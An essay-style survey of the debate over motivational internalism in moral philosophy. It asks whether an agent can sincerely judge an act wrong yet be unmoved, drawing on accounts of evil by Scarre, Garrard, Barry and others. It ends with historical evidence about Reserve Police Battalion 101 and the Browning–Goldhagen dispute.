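# Moral blindness and internalism: can an agent grasp a moral reason yet fail to be moved by it?

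## The question and the terms it needs

Motivational internalism and motivational externalism are rival views in moral philosophy about whether judging an act to be wrong necessarily motivates a person to avoid it. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely makes such a judgement must have at least some motivation to act on it. Externalists hold that a person can see that an act is wrong and have no motive at all to avoid it. The dispute bears on how to describe people who do terrible things, what it takes to have a moral opinion and, less obviously, whether there are any moral facts.

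A landlord keeps a departing tenant's deposit, though she left the flat spotless and he knows he owes her the money. When a friend asks, he says that keeping it is wrong. He isn't joking, showing off, or reporting what other people would think. He then books a holiday with the money and isn't troubled by what he has done.

Perhaps he is morally blind and does not really understand what he is saying. He has learnt which acts people call wrong, much as a colour-blind person can learn that people call ripe tomatoes red, but he does not see how the tenant's claim counts against keeping her money. Or perhaps he is morally indifferent, and understands this as well as anyone but is not moved by it. Or perhaps he feels some pull towards paying her back, but wants the holiday more.

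That last description need not be a case of weakness of will, though it sounds like one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes a weak-willed person as someone who acts freely and intentionally against her own judgement of which option is better, all things considered. A landlord who thinks "it's wrong, but on the whole the holiday is worth it" is doing what he thinks best, and gives morality little weight in that judgement.

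A moral judgement here is the landlord's sincere verdict, not the sentence he utters. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) likewise uses "judge" for a state of mind rather than a speech act.

"Reason" has two senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone responds to it. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone in fact acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to do so. In the landlord's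 case, most people would say that the debt is a normative reason to pay. His motivating reason for keeping the money is the holiday.

Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) shaped much of the modern debate, instead reserves "motivating reason" for the psychological states that cause an action. In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) points out that people sometimes act on autopilot, with no consideration in mind at all. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) concedes that the considerations an agent attends to do motivate in a sense, but only because of the desires and beliefs in the background. This leaves a fairly small disagreement, but we can still know what the landlord had in view without knowing why the holiday moved him and the debt did not.

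### Two theses with one name

Philosophers also use "internalism" for two different theses. Motivational internalism is the thesis that anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motivation to act on it. Reasons internalism is the thesis that an agent has a normative reason to act only if it could motivate that agent under suitable conditions, such as sound deliberation. On the first thesis, if the landlord really thinks he is doing wrong, he must have some motivation to stop. On the second, he has a reason to stop only if it could motivate him under those conditions.

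Bernard Williams is the best-known defender of reasons internalism. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he ties a person's reasons to their "subjective motivational set", which includes loyalties, projects and habits of feeling as well as desires, rather than to whatever they want at the moment. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes the petrol in front of him is gin, thinks he has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but he is mistaken. Someone may also have a reason he doesn't know about, because he has missed a fact that bears on something he already cares about.

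Other versions differ over the "suitable conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) lists full information, vivid awareness of the relevant facts, practical rationality and ideal virtue among the proposals. On a stricter version, the Humean theory of reasons, there is no such idealising condition, and a person has a reason only if acting on it would serve some desire she actually has. At the lax end, the thesis becomes empty if "fully rational" just means "motivated by all the reasons one has", because every reason would then motivate a fully rational person by definition.

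A philosopher can accept either form of internalism and reject the other. Suppose that nothing the landlord cares about would lead him to pay the tenant back, however carefully he thought it over. A philosopher who accepts only reasons internalism can say that the landlord has no reason to pay but still sincerely judges it wrong not to. One who accepts only motivational internalism will say that the landlord has a reason to pay, since the money is the tenant's, but that if he is not at all motivated to pay, he does not really judge that he is doing wrong.

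Both combinations have had defenders, or at least philosophers who come close to defending them. Smith classes Philippa Foot's work of the early 1970s as externalist about moral judgement. She reconciled morality with the Humean theory of reasons by denying that an agent always has a reason not to do what is wrong. John McDowell holds that moral beliefs can move people without a separate desire, but other philosophers commonly count him as an externalist about reasons.

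People understandably confuse the two, because motivational internalism seems to follow from a claim Williams grants and a further assumption that is open to doubt. Williams grants that believing one has a reason to act plausibly brings some motivation with it, so long as the link is not so tight that weakness of will becomes impossible. The further assumption is that to judge an act wrong is to judge that one has a reason not to do it. However, a person might judge that she ought to keep a promise and never consider whether that gives her a reason, or she might believe, rightly or wrongly, that morality and reasons are separate matters.

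### How much internalists claim

Unconditional motivational internalism is the view that, necessarily, a person who judges an act wrong has some motivation not to do it, whatever state she is in.

Internalists claim only that a moral judgement brings some motivation. Plato, at least as J. L. Mackie read him, thought that knowledge of the good overrules every contrary inclination, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected anything so strong. The motivation can lose to greed, fear or convenience every time, so the fact that a person knowingly did wrong is not by itself evidence against internalism. A sincere moral judgement with no motivation at all would refute unconditional internalism, but that is much harder to establish. The landlord's untroubled sleep suggests such a case but doesn't prove it,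 since a motive can be too weak to keep anyone awake.

Even this modest amount of motivation seems too much to require of everyone. Depression or exhaustion seems able to remove a person's motivation without changing her judgement. Eggers observes in *Unconditional motivational internalism and Hume's lesson* that weaker forms of internalism now dominate the debate. The main one is conditional internalism, which holds that, necessarily, if a person judges that she ought to do something, then she has some motivation to do it, provided that she is in condition C.

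Almost everything then depends on C. Björklund and colleagues find three main candidates in the literature, and the landlord comes out differently under each:

- Suppose C is psychological normality. Then he can judge that he is doing wrong and feel nothing only if something has disturbed his ordinary functioning, as depression might.
- Suppose C is practical rationality. Then he can be calm, healthy and wholly indifferent, but he is irrational, because his motives fail to match his own beliefs about what he has reason to do.
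- Suppose C is moral perceptiveness. Then his trouble is that he has not properly seen what the tenant's claim amounts to, and what looked like indifference is really a kind of blindness.

Conditional internalism also becomes trivially true if a rational person is defined as one who wants to do what she judges best. The philosopher Adina Roskies has pressed this objection, and a conditional internalist can answer it only with an account of rationality (or normality, or perceptiveness) that does not build that motivation into the definition.

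Deferred internalists loosen the link in another way. They allow that a person can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it, as long as suitably connected judgements do motivate, perhaps her own earlier ones or those of her community. For example, a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years may lose all motivation to continue and still judge that she ought to. But on this view, someone who had never felt any moral motivation, in a community where no one else had either, would not be making moral judgements.

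In another version of internalism, the necessity comes from how we classify states of mind. Jon Tresan compares this to how we classify planets. A planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we don't count a body as a planet unless it does. Nothing in the body's inner nature forces it to orbit. Similarly, a belief might count as a moral belief only if motivation accompanies it, even though the belief itself produces no more motivation than any other. Björklund and colleagues call this non-constitutional internalism.

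Externalists reject the necessary link between moral judgement and motivation. Most of them hold that the landlord's motive to act on his judgement comes from something separate, such as a desire to do right, concern for the tenant or fear for his reputation. David Brink argues that if Hume was right that sympathy runs deep in human nature, moral motivation can be widespread and predictable without being necessary. Internalists and externalists can therefore expect much the same behaviour from most people most of the time. They disagree about the exceptions, above all the amoralist, a real or imagined person who makes sincere moral judgements and is wholly unmoved by them.

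### The inconsistent triad

Philosophers would probably care less about such people if internalism did not also belong to a puzzle about what moral judgements are. In Smith's formulation, slightly simplified, three claims each look plausible and seem unable to be true together:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about an objective matter of fact, namely what it is right to do.
2. If someone judges that it is right to do something then, other things being equal, she is motivated to do it.
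3. Motivation needs a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and no belief entails a desire.

The last is the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, although scholars dispute whether he held it. On this theory, a belief moves someone to act only when combined with a desire. For example, a patient may believe that an antibiotic will cure her infection and still not take it. She must also want to get well, or at least care about something the cure would bring.

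If the landlord's judgement is a belief, and no belief entails a desire, then someone could share his belief without any desire to act on it. That person would judge the act wrong but have no motivation to avoid it. Internalists say no such person can exist, at least among people who are functioning properly, so at least one of these claims has to be given up.

Expressivists (also called non-cognitivists), such as A. J. Ayer, reject the claim that moral judgements express beliefs. On their view, to judge that keeping the deposit is wrong is to be against keeping it, so the judgement already includes a motive. A landlord who is not at all against keeping the money has not made the judgement, even if he told his friend that he had. Externalists such as Foot reject the necessary link between judgement and motivation, so they can accept that the landlord judges it wrong to keep the money and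 is not moved. Anti-Humeans such as McDowell reject the Humean theory. They think that a moral belief can move a person directly or produce a desire that does, and they tend to attribute a failure of motivation to a failure of understanding.

Russ Shafer-Landau rejects both internalism and the Humean theory. He thinks moral beliefs can motivate on their own, but may not when someone is extremely exhausted or seriously depressed. Smith keeps all three claims by treating moral judgements as beliefs about what everyone would want if fully rational. Thirty years after his book, he still regards the triad as the central organising problem of metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true.

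The case for the Humean theory rests largely on a contrast called direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to fit the world, so contrary evidence counts against them, whereas desires are supposed to get the world to fit them and can persist when the world frustrates them. Humeans argue that a single state with both directions of fit would be incoherent. Margaret Little replies that the two directions can concern different things. A good person's state of mind may fit the world in representing that someone ought to get help, while also being directed at bringing that help about. Her reply seems to answer the charge of incoherence, though it doesn't show that anyone has such states.

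Anti-Humeans also appeal to experience. Shafer-Landau describes a woman who convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer, enrols in law school, finds the work dreary and leaves after a summer of carpentry. He suggests that she enrolled because of a false belief about her own desires. A Humean can answer that she did want to be a lawyer until she found out what it involved, or that she wanted to please her parents. Nothing in the story rules out either answer, and the same problem will arise with real wrongdoers, since one can nearly always posit another desire.

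The triad has less force under conditional internalism. If the link holds only in rational people, an irrational person can have the belief without the desire, so the judgement can still be a belief. As Björklund and colleagues note, this weakens the argument from internalism to expressivism. Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington have proposed rebuilding the puzzle around a weaker link that holds only for someone who *knows* what is right and is practically rational. Smith objects that this doesn't fit the history, because expressivists came to their view by thinking that moral judgement itself motivates, and they did not believe in moral knowledge to begin with. He seems right about the history, but the cases have to help answer whether the stronger link is true.

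### Socrates, Aristotle and two questions

The puzzle about knowing wrongdoers is far older than this vocabulary. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates gets the company to agree that no one willingly pursues what he thinks is evil. He knows the popular view that people overpowered by food, drink or sex do what they know to be wicked, and he tries to explain it away. As Hughes reconstructs his reasoning in *Moral failure*, to do wrong is to harm oneself, which nobody would knowingly wish to do, so wrongdoers must have misunderstood or miscalculated. Aristotle replied in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that this plainly contradicts the observed facts. His weak-willed man thinks he ought not to pursue a pleasure but does so under the influence of passion. Aristotle says that a person can have knowledge without using it, as people do when they are asleep, mad or drunk, and that passion puts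 us in a similar state. The man may still say the right words, but this doesn't prove that he fully knows what he is saying, since a drunk can recite the verses of the philosopher Empedocles and beginners in a science can string its phrases together before they know it. Aristotle concludes that appetite does not overcome knowledge in the full sense, and he allows that Socrates' position seems to follow.

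The landlord fits neither of the characters that Aristotle contrasts here. He is not the weak-willed man, because he is calm and no passion controls him. He is not the self-indulgent man either, because that man thinks he ought to choose the present pleasure, while the landlord thinks he ought not to.

With him, as with anyone who seems to know better, we need to find out what he grasped and what moved him. Aristotle's drunk shows that someone can talk fluently about morality while grasping very little of it. Conduct is a poor guide to what moves a person, because a motive outweighed by others may have no visible effect on what they do. Hesitation, excuses and concealment are better signs, but they also need interpretation. If the landlord crosses the road whenever he sees his old tenant, he may have a guilty conscience, or he may only want to avoid an awkward conversation.

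## Scarre on evildoers who understand but are not moved

In *Can Evil Attract?* (2000), Geoffrey Scarre, a moral philosopher at Durham University, argues that it is hard to make sense of anyone doing something for the reason that it is bad. This claim is narrower than Socrates' denial that anyone willingly pursues what he thinks is evil, and it leaves more room for people who know that they are doing wrong. Others had held that the perceived badness of an act can be a reason for performing it, in some circumstances or for some people. Scarre discusses the apparent counter-examples and dismisses them.

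This doesn't rule out doing what one thinks is bad. The landlord can keep his tenant's deposit and think it wrong, so long as he keeps it for the sake of the holiday. It would be much stranger if he said he kept it because keeping it was wrong. To judge an act bad is to find something against it, so he would be saying that what he holds against the act is what drew him to it. Most of us would ask what he got out of doing wrong. If he said that he enjoys getting away with things, or that he is tired of people telling him what to do, he would start to make sense, but only because he had told us something he likes about the act besides its badness.

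A torturer may love the screams. He is then attracted to something that makes his act bad, not to the badness itself, and he might enjoy himself just as much if he thought torture was fine. Colin McGinn's view in *The Uniformity of Evil* is closer to a real rival. He holds that an evil act is one the agent intends under the description "destruction of the good", so the agent has to know what he is doing. But we can still ask why he wants to destroy the good. A boy may smash his sister's violin because he knows it is a fine instrument, but his motive is probably envy.

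### Stolen pears and Milton's Satan

Augustine's *Confessions* supplies the most famous apparent counter-example. When Augustine was sixteen, he and some friends stole pears. The fruit was not tempting to look at or to eat, the boys knew where to find better, and they ended up feeding it to pigs. Allan Hazlett, in *Non-Moral Evil*, quotes Augustine as saying that "our only pleasure in doing it was that it was forbidden". Augustine looks for another explanation but, as *Augustine and Anselm on the Essence of Moral Responsibility* (2007) emphasises, keeps rejecting those he finds. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft* calls this acting "under the guise of the bad", or doing wrong with no purpose beyond its being wrong.

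Someone who agrees with Scarre can point to the word "pleasure". The boys had fun breaking a rule together, and Augustine says later in the same book that he would not have done it alone. This doesn't fully answer the case, because the fun seems to have depended on the theft's being wrong. But a climber can likewise enjoy a route only because it is dangerous. The danger helps to explain her enjoyment, but she doesn't treat danger in itself as a point in favour of anything, and she wouldn't look for it in medical treatment, for example.

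The drawback of this defence is that no confession could ever be evidence against Scarre's view if any enjoyment at all counts as a good that the agent saw in the act.

Milton's Satan seems harder to explain away. In *Paradise Lost* he says, "Evil, be thou my good", and Alfred Archer, in *Evil and Moral Detachment*, takes him to desire what is bad. But the line can also be read as support for Scarre, because Satan asks evil to become his good, as we would expect if nobody can pursue a thing without seeing some good in it.

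In *Wickedness Redux*, Peter Brian Barry doubts that Satan does evil for its own sake. Satan envies God, laments that pride and ambition threw him down, and swings between remorse and indignation, so he may find his war on God attractive as a rebellion and not as a wrong. Barry also points out that Satan says farewell to remorse before he says "Evil, be thou my good", and that he seems just as wicked immediately before the line as immediately after it, which suggests that the line expresses a wickedness he already had.

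Archer adds the example of Jemand von Niemand, a doctor in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* who makes a mother choose which of her two children to save from the gas chamber. The narrator guesses that von Niemand has lost all sense of sin, and with it his belief in God, and hopes to regain both by committing the worst sin he can imagine. He therefore needs the act to be wrong, but as a means to a further end, much as a man who wants a night in a warm cell needs to break the law. Scarre's thesis can allow for that.

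Archer may still be right that these people see the moral reasons against what they do, since they could not otherwise go looking for something wrong. But they don't show indifference. The young Augustine is thrilled that the theft is wrong, and Satan feels remorse before he bids it farewell.

### Evil as a missing motive

Hazlett distinguishes wicked people who are attracted to badness, or to death, pain and humiliation, from those who are indifferent to these things. If Scarre is right, what seems to be attraction to badness as such must really be attraction to something else. Indifference doesn't need to be reinterpreted in this way, because an indifferent person has some ordinary aim, such as money or promotion, and lacks the concern that would stop most of us from doing such harm to other people in pursuit of it.

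We can explain why the landlord kept the money by saying that he wanted a holiday, a wish as innocent as anyone's, and that the tenant's claim did nothing to hold him back. We don't need to add that he had a taste for wrongdoing, just as we don't need to find a fault in a car's engine to explain why it hit a wall when its brakes failed. Adam Morton's account of evil is similar. He thinks that people do evil when their deliberations get past the psychological barriers that ought to stop them from even considering harming or humiliating others.

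Evil could in this way be a deficiency of motivation. The argument about attraction doesn't prove this, since someone could accept all of it and still hold that evildoers don't understand what they are doing. But if Scarre is right, we can't explain the actions of those who do understand by saying that badness itself attracts them. Daniel Haybron leaves both possibilities open in *Consistency of Character and the Character of Evil*, where he defends the view that morality and the good move evil people little or not at all, "or even perversely".

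Real evildoers seem to fit the idea of a missing motive better than that of a love of evil. Barry thinks we oddly aggrandise the Nazis if we say they did evil for its own sake. Franz Stangl, who commanded the Treblinka death camp, said he acted to survive. Archer makes a similar point against Hillel Steiner, who holds that evil acts are wrong acts that give their doers pleasure. On that view, Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps, would not count as an evildoer, because he called a killing he witnessed "a horrible sight" and refused to look into a truck full of corpses when told to.

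Revulsion at corpses is not a moral judgement, however, and Eichmann's case leaves it unclear whether he understood that he was doing wrong.

### Accounts that blame the understanding

Several philosophers think that evildoers typically do not understand that their actions are evil. John Kekes argues that their passions keep them "from seeing their actions as evil or acknowledging their moral significance". But evildoers who fail to acknowledge that significance may still understand it, because people can refuse to acknowledge what they see quite well.

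Kekes's own cases seem rather different from one another. Two appear in *The Way of the Wicked*, a review of his work in the magazine *First Things*. One is Robespierre, whom Kekes treats as an example of the dangers of utopian politics. A fanatic of that kind may well think that terror is right. The other is John Allen, a criminal who hurt people for his own enjoyment and whose violence Kekes traces to boredom with ordinary life. Allen plainly knew that he was hurting people, but his enjoyment is little evidence of whether he also understood why this mattered.

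Hannah Arendt, who reported on Eichmann's trial, wrote that he "never realized what he was doing". She blamed thoughtlessness, which she distinguished from stupidity. She also wrote that criminals of his type act in circumstances that make it almost impossible for them "to know or to feel" that they are doing wrong. Arendt may have had no reason to choose between "know" and "feel", but the dispute over internalism is about whether a person can know that an act is wrong without feeling it, or at least without having any motive to act on that knowledge.

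Simple moral blindness does not describe Eichmann very well. Barry recounts that Eichmann once slapped the leader of Vienna's Jewish community, apologised repeatedly in front of his own staff, and remained bothered by it. So he had some grasp of what it is to wrong somebody. Perhaps he never applied it to the deportations, or perhaps he did and didn't care. At his trial he claimed to have lived by Kant's principle of duty, and got the wording nearly right. But he had also declared that he would jump into his grave laughing, because having five million Jews on his conscience gave him such satisfaction. Barry doesn't settle what Eichmann's character was, which seems sensible, and Archer concedes that Arendt may have misread his psychology.

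Scarre has also written about deluded wrongdoers. *Understanding the Moral Phenomenology of the Third Reich* (1998) concerns how far to hold Germans responsible if they were dupes of a "hallucinatory ideology". Such dupes would be blind to the wrong rather than indifferent to it.

### Silencing

Eve Garrard has the most developed account of evil as a kind of blindness, which builds on John McDowell's model of virtue. McDowell thinks being virtuous is largely a matter of perceiving situations correctly. A kind person notices that a friend is upset and sees that this calls for a response, and seeing this properly is enough to move her. Suppose that staying with the friend means missing a party. A merely self-controlled (or "continent") person feels tempted by the party and resists. A fully virtuous person has nothing to resist, because her friend's distress doesn't just outweigh the party but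 silences it, so that the party doesn't strike her as any reason to leave.

In papers published in 1998 and 2002, Garrard inverts this picture. She distinguishes between two kinds of silencing:

- In metaphysical silencing, a consideration really does stop being a reason because of something else in the situation. A football fan on his way to a match sees a child drowning, and his wish to arrive on time is no longer any reason at all to keep going.
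- In psychological silencing, a consideration does not strike someone as a reason, whether or not it is one. An inconsiderate housemate leaves dirty dishes lying around, and it doesn't register with him that the inconvenience to others counts against this.

In a virtuous person, the two kinds of silencing match. The fan who goes to save the child doesn't think about the kick-off, and he is right not to. In an evil person, they are reversed. If a man tortures a prisoner for pleasure, the prisoner's agony matters so much that the man's pleasure is no reason at all to torture him. Yet the man treats the agony as no reason to stop, rather than as a reason that his pleasure outweighs. Garrard requires the silenced reasons to be overwhelmingly strong, so the housemate is not evil.

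Her wording leaves it unclear whether the evildoer is blind to the reasons against his act, indifferent to them, or both. She calls him "blind and deaf" to these reasons, but she also writes that his victims' sufferings play no part in his practical deliberations, which would be just as true of someone who understood and did not care. Archer takes her evildoers to be simply unaware of these reasons, whereas Hazlett lists her view among the accounts of indifference.

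The torturer enjoys his prisoner's agony, so he must know about it. On Garrard's account, he is morally blind because he doesn't see that the agony is a reason to stop. Whether he can still see that torture is wrong depends on how wrongness is related to reasons. If judging an act wrong includes judging that one has a reason not to do it, he can't sincerely judge that torturing the prisoner is wrong. But if a person can judge an act wrong without seeing any reason to avoid it, the torturer may recognize that the torture is wrong and not care, while still failing to see the reason to stop.

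Barry suggests dividing silencing in a similar way. Some people fail to recognise that a reason exists, which he calls a failure of receptivity, and others recognise it but fail to respond, which he calls a failure of reactivity. Archer answers that Satan and von Niemand have neither failing, since they see the moral reasons and act as they do because of them. He adds that some evil people respond to some moral reasons.

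Archer also objects to the account of virtuous people. Susan Wolf distinguishes between a loving saint, who is happy to help others, and a rational saint, who sacrifices her own interests for theirs. The rational saint may be well aware of what she is giving up, so it seems that a person can be extremely good without silencing anything.

These are good objections to a theory of what all evil people, or all saints, have in common. They don't rule out that some people's minds work as Garrard describes, and there is no obvious reason to expect one model to fit Eichmann, John Allen and Satan. Luke Russell defines evil without referring to any such psychology. *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* quotes his definition, on which an evil act is either a wrong that does extreme harm to at least one victim and for which the wrongdoer is fully culpable, or an act suitably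 connected to a harm of that kind. Evildoers can then be indifferent, or even morally blind if their blindness doesn't excuse them. If Russell is right, we can't find out what evildoers understand by studying the concept of evil.

### Who believes what

Ronald Milo, as Barry presents him, divides wicked people into conscious wrongdoers, who believe that what they do is wrong, and unconscious wrongdoers, who do not. Most of the characters discussed so far fit this classification, though some of the placements are tentative.

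| Kind of wickedness | What the wrongdoer believes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Perverse (unconscious) | The act is right | Robespierre, if he was sincere |
| Morally negligent (unconscious) | Acts of some kind are wrong, but this is not an act of that kind | Arendt's Eichmann |
| Amoral (unconscious) | The act is neither right nor wrong, because he has no principles about such acts | Garrard's evildoer, if he sees neither the reason nor the wrong |
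| Preferential (conscious) | The act is wrong, but he wants to do it more than he wants to avoid it | The landlord, if he feels some pull towards paying |
| Indifferent (conscious) | The act is wrong, and he feels no remorse or shame | The landlord, if he feels no such pull |

Milo also describes a Christian conception of wickedness, in which people likewise know they are doing wrong and feel no remorse or shame. Most of Kekes's evildoers are unconscious wrongdoers, since their passions keep them from seeing the nature of their acts.

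Milo's amoral person makes no moral judgement about his act, so he is not the amoralist of the debate over internalism.

Internalists can accept every kind of person in the table except perhaps the indifferent. Even a man who feels no remorse or shame about keeping the deposit may still very slightly prefer not to cheat people.

Barry thinks some of these people are also morally worse than others. The preferentially wicked have some desire to act rightly, which makes them better than people who have none. The perversely wicked have what Milo calls the "saving grace of conscientiousness", since they are trying to do right. The indifferent are therefore among the candidates for the worst people.

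### Humane principles and detachment

Stanley Benn, whose work Barry develops, holds that wicked people "must have within their repertoire some humane principles". This may seem odd, because it implies that someone who understands morality can be worse than someone who does not. Benn imagines Aztec priests who sacrifice innocent people to their gods, wrongly believe that this is right, and have no access to principles that would let them see otherwise. Hitler did have access to such principles, because the European moral tradition gave him ample reason to treat the suffering of Jews as mattering. Benn therefore clears the priests of wickedness but not Hitler.

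Barry argues, more precisely, that an evil person must be at least weakly receptive to moral reasons. This means that in some nearby possible situation, with his way of deliberating unchanged, he would recognise a moral reason and believe that he should act on it. He must also be weakly reactive, meaning that in some nearby situation he would do what the reason favours, for that reason.

Someone who lacked these capacities altogether would be deaf to moral criticism and incapable of a single decent act, more like a monster from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* than a human being. Barry thinks blaming such a creature makes no sense, so "evil", our harshest term of moral condemnation, can't properly apply to it. (Psychopaths are a difficult case for Barry because philosophers often think they cannot respond to moral reasons.) The argument depends on treating "evil" as a term of blame, so someone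 who uses it more like "deadly" has no reason to accept the conclusion.

Barry adds that evil people are disposed to act wrongly and to knowingly cross lines that decent people regard as prohibitions. This still isn't enough to make someone evil, as Stanley Milgram's experiments show. Sixty-five per cent of Milgram's subjects were willing to give what they took to be a 450-volt shock to a man who had screamed and then gone quiet, and it is implausible that so many of us are evil. So Barry adds the condition that evil people tend to feel no pain over choices that decent people would find painful. He suggests that if the murderer Robert Alton Harris meant it when he mouthed "I'm sorry" to a victim's father just before his execution, he was perhaps no longer evil by then, however bad he still was.

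Barry's conditions suggest someone who understands and is not moved, but they don't strictly require that. A man can knowingly cross a line that decent people recognise because he thinks they are fools, and then he hasn't judged the act wrong himself. He can also be able to respond to moral reasons in some nearby situation without having noticed the reason in this one.

The evidence for such an ability can also be thin. Barry thinks Eichmann seems weakly responsive to moral reasons, partly because Eichmann once helped a half-Jewish cousin of his stepmother emigrate to Switzerland. But Eichmann could have done this as a family favour, without seeing anything wrong in what he did to others.

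Archer's own account comes closer to what internalists have to worry about. He argues that moral saints and evil people are alike in that neither feels much conflict between moral concerns and their other concerns. A saint has built moral concerns into the commitments that define her. An evil person has removed them from his character completely, which Archer calls moral detachment.

Detachment doesn't seem to require ignorance. A chess player who has given up the game can still see that a move is a blunder, though she no longer cares who wins, and a detached person might still tell right from wrong in the same way. Internalists will ask whether he is making moral judgements or only reporting other people's. Satan, whom Archer uses against Garrard, is also an awkward case for detachment, because he does not behave like someone who has stopped caring about morality, unless a passion for evil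 doesn't count as a moral concern.

### The difficulty for internalists

Suppose an official takes a bribe to send an innocent man back to a country where the police will torture him. The official knows what torture is and sincerely judges that he is doing wrong, but he has no motivation at all to stop. He is doing it only for the money, not because the wrongness attracts him.

If such a person is possible, unconditional motivational internalism is false, and no historian has to find a real one.

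An internalist can say, as McDowell's model suggests, that the official does not really understand, and uses the word "wrong" without properly seeing what the prisoner's situation demands. She can instead call him irrational, but then she must give up unconditional internalism for the conditional kind. Or she can follow Williams and deny that he has any reason to refuse the bribe, if nothing he cares about could lead him to refuse it. This makes his indifference less puzzling, but he still lacks the motivation that unconditional internalism says he must have.

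## Police Battalion 101, Himmler and Huckleberry Finn

We can stipulate what the official who takes the bribe thinks, because he is imaginary. For real killers we need evidence, and one German police unit left an unusual amount of it. Reserve Police Battalion 101 had around 500 members, nearly all of them German, and took part in the murder of Polish Jews between 1942 and 1944. Zangwill, in *Perpetrator Motivation*, says they killed around 40,000 Jews and deported another 40,000 or so to the death camps. The Holocaust Chronicle gives 38,000 shot and 45,000 deported to Treblinka by the end of 1943, but these totals include people shot or deported by other police units.

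In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Christopher Browning (1991) drew on the post-war interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. The rank and file were 39 years old on average and came mostly from Hamburg, one of the least Nazi cities in Germany, where many had been dock workers or lorry drivers. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party. All the men had grown up before Hitler came to power.

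### The offer at Józefów

On 13 July 1942 the battalion arrived at the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. Its commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, had tears in his eyes as he explained the orders. The men were to pick out the young male Jews for a labour camp and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp said that he didn't like the orders either, but that they came from above, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he told the older men that any of them who did not feel up to the task could step out. One man did. When his captain began to berate him, Trapp told the captain to hold his tongue, and ten or twelve others came forward.

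More men dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for other work, and a few hung around the trucks trying to look busy. One man fired past his fourth victim, ran into the forest and vomited. Most of the others went on shooting until dusk. In *Ordinary Men* (2024), an excerpt from his 1992 book, Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers.

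Most perpetrators said after the war that they had no choice, but Browning reports that in hundreds of trials no defendant could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to the dire punishment they all claimed to have feared. In this battalion, a reserve lieutenant whom Browning calls Buchmann refused before the massacre began and openly disapproved of it. Trapp protected him, and Buchmann later returned to Hamburg and was promoted. Ordinary policemen who refused might get extra guard duty and face their comrades' contempt.

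### Why the men killed

In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen argues that the men killed because they thought it right. He attributes to them an "eliminationist" anti-Semitism, the belief that Germany should get rid of the Jews by expelling or murdering them. He thinks this belief was the only motive that mattered, but that it led to the Holocaust only because a state and a war gave the killers the opportunity.

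Browning thinks that only a minority of the men held such views. The rest had absorbed a milder prejudice that still let them count Jews as part of the enemy, and he explains their killing mainly by conformity and deference to authority. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and seemed to reproach them for doing it, and he had nobody else to turn to in a hostile country. Browning gives conformity the larger role at Józefów because the major, who wept and offered his men a way out, was a weak authority figure.

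Zangwill finds much of the evidence on both sides inconclusive. Goldhagen points to photographs in which the men look cheerful and proud of their work. But the photographs, or the men in them, may not be typical, and people who pose for a camera put on the expression they want others to remember. Jewish survivors' accounts of the cruelty are better evidence, because the killers had no reason to court the survivors' opinion. The survivors describe men who killed with joy and hatred. However, a man can enjoy doing what he believes is wrong, so the killers' pleasure doesn't show that they approved.

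Browning's evidence that the men were sickened and depressed has the same weakness. A rat-catcher may hate his work and still think it worthwhile. Munch-Jurisic (2022), in *Perpetrator Disgust*, argues more generally that nausea and distress in killers are not a reliable sign of moral judgement. She finds that killers who feel this way mostly try to overcome their discomfort, and that this usually leads to more violence.

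One policeman said the men had not reflected on the killing. Browning takes this as a sign that they did not act on moral convictions, but Zangwill suggests that they may not have reflected because the killing seemed obviously right to them. He compares them to a Pole who fed hungry Jews when they came out of the forest and who also said he hadn't thought anything of it.

Goldhagen also asks why men who disapproved would have ignored Trapp's offer. Zangwill replies that authority can exert pressure without threats, and that some of the men may have neither approved nor disapproved.

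Zangwill is more impressed that Germans sometimes killed Jews against orders to keep them alive. In a variation on Milgram's shock experiment, two authorities gave contradictory orders, one to continue and one to stop, and every subject stopped. If the policemen had merely been deferring to authority, an order to spare people should have stopped them too. He admits that this argument assumes that those who disobeyed were not just an extreme minority, were not killing for pleasure, and were not still carrying out earlier orders.

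Browning's witnesses also describe policemen who disobeyed orders in the opposite direction, by not shooting infants or people in hiding when nobody was watching. The witnesses had a legal motive to say so. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, prosecutors began to investigate the battalion in 1962 and put fourteen of its members on trial in 1967.

Zangwill concludes that eliminationist anti-Semitism was necessary to bring most of the men to kill, but not sufficient. They also believed in obedience. Milgram's subjects were less willing to obey a scruffily dressed experimenter, which suggests that obedience depends partly on what people think of the authority. Zangwill thinks the men's two motives strengthened each other, because their belief in the cause made the orders seem legitimate, and orders from a proper authority made the killing seem legitimate.

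He makes a good case that the men valued obedience. The claim that most of them would not have killed without eliminationist anti-Semitism is harder to support, because he has rejected or weakened nearly all of Goldhagen's arguments for it, and the best remaining one depends on assumptions he merely finds plausible.

### What this means for internalism

If Goldhagen is right, the men were morally blind. They thought they ought to kill Jews and were motivated to do so, just as internalists would expect.

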